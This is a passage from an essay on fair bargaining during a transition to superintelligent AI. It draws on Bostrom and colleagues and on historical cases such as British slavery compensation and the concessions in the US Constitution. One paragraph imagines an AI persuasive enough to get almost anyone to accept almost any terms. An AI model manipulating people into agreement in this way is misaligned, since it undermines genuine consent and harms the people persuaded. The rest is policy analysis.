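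British taxpayers had a weaker complaint. Most adults could not vote in 1833, and later generations inherited the debt. The National Archives' *1833 abolition of slavery act and compensation claims* reports that the government did not finish repaying it until 2015, by which time descendants of the enslaved were among the taxpayers. But the debt was a fixed sum that any later government could have repaid sooner, and it may have helped to end a far greater injustice.

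Waiting for everyone's consent can harm people who have no say, because the existing injustice continues in the meantime. Reformers may therefore have to bargain on their behalf. They should compare the deal with what those people could expect without it, not just add up the gains to society as a whole.

Agreement may also be poor evidence that a deal is fair. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an AI so persuasive that it could get almost anyone to accept almost any terms. They suggest that consent might count only if the person had help from an equally capable AI adviser.

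#### Sharing the benefit of a risk

Bostrom and colleagues propose a Risk Compensation Principle, which would give outsiders a claim even if they have no power to obstruct. Under it, policymakers should consider compensating people for the risks that others impose on them, especially when nobody could compensate them after a disaster. Their example is a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. If superintelligence might kill her, fairness requires that she also share in the benefits if it goes well.

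Suppose a project has a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, and each of 8 billion people would want $5,000 to accept that risk. Compensating them all would cost $40 trillion, about a third of the world's annual output. No company could pay this in advance, so giving people a share of later profits is more realistic.

The principle would give a villager and a billionaire similar claims if they face the same danger, so it doesn't support giving the billionaire extra for his power to block the project. But the girl may not have wanted to take the risk at any price, and giving her a share of the profits is not the same as getting her permission. Bostrom and colleagues add that making innovators pay for every risk, without crediting them for benefits to others, could discourage useful experiments.

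### Rich but powerless

Epsilon-magnanimity is the claim that even slight generosity could meet many needs in a very rich world. If it is true, a bargain that keeps the powerful in power is easier to accept. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of an official who cares a great deal about cheap meat and very little about animals. He allows factory farming while the country is poor, but restricts it once the country is so rich that the extra cost of treating animals well hardly matters. An official who cared nothing for animals would never restrict it, however rich the country became.

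The example works because nobody wants animals to suffer for its own sake, and kindness to them competes with other aims only for resources. Political power is different. Imagine 8 billion people, each with an income of $1 million a year, under a council that controls the army, the law and the most capable AI. The council gives everyone else 0.1 per cent of the votes on each decision, a share that might abolish poverty if it were money. But one vote in 1,000 can matter only when the council divides almost evenly, and economic growth will never make it matter more.

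The council could still partly satisfy people's desire for power. Bostrom and colleagues think that most people mainly want control over their own lives, and the council could let them choose their work, religion and home while giving up little. But people would have no way to defend these freedoms. If each new council had a 2 per cent chance of abolishing them, these freedoms would have only a 36 per cent chance of surviving fifty changes of council.

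People might also want a part in public decisions. Bostrom and colleagues give several reasons for political participation: it brings more information into decisions, helps different interests count, and may be good in itself. They suggest that superintelligent AI could make participation unnecessary for the first two purposes by learning what everyone knows and wants. They are unsure whether the third reason would still hold, since wanting to take part might come to look "quaint and perverse" if taking part only made decisions worse.

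Their suggestion about interests depends on who controls the AI. The council's systems could identify exactly what the public wants, and the council could still ignore it. So epsilon-magnanimity may justify tolerating very unequal wealth, but it is a poor reason to tolerate such unequal power. Bostrom and colleagues do not use it that way, and they separately favour keeping power fairly widely distributed.

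### Concessions that end and concessions that last

The United States Constitution, drafted in 1787, contains both temporary and lasting concessions. Congress could not ban the import of slaves before 1808, which satisfied states that wanted the trade to continue. Small states received as many senators as large ones, and no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. The concession on the slave trade was far crueller, but it expired, and Congress banned the trade from the first day it could. Equal representation in the Senate remains, while the population gap between the largest and smallest states has grown. In 1790 Virginia had about 13 times as many people as Delaware, and by 2020 California had 68 times as many as Wyoming.

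A permanent concession needs a stronger justification than a temporary one, partly because it keeps doing harm after the original danger has passed. Suppose a guarantee to incumbents prevents a conflict that would do 60 units of harm, but does 4 units of harm a year to everyone else. A ten-year guarantee would do 40 units of harm and be worthwhile, while a permanent one would pass 60 after fifteen years and continue to do harm. Most of the people harmed will not have been alive to object when the guarantee was made, and they may be unable to correct a mistake in its terms.

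Even a permanent guarantee would be better than the alternative if incumbents would otherwise start a war that killed everyone, since that loss would be permanent too. Reformers would have to show that the threat was real and that no temporary guarantee would prevent the war. The incumbents could argue that a temporary guarantee is useless to them if their enemies can ruin them on the day it expires.

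Reformers can address much of this concern by treating incumbents' safety separately from their power. Everyone can have permanent protection from violence, arbitrary imprisonment and poverty, so giving it to incumbents takes nothing from anyone else. But a guaranteed majority of votes is valuable only because other people don't have one. Reformers could therefore offer incumbents lasting safety, but extra votes or control only for a fixed term.

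The aim of continuity can blur this distinction. One reader's summary, *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, describes continuity as a call for policies that sustain the existing distribution of wealth and power. Bostrom and colleagues ask only that this distribution not change more than necessary during the transition, so voters could still change it later.

Even a concession with an end date may need to change before that date. Britain's apprentices became free in 1838, two years before the longest terms would have run out, because legislators could still amend the law. If the bargain had put the owners' rights beyond amendment, the apprentices with the longest terms would have had to wait until 1840 unless their former owners released them.
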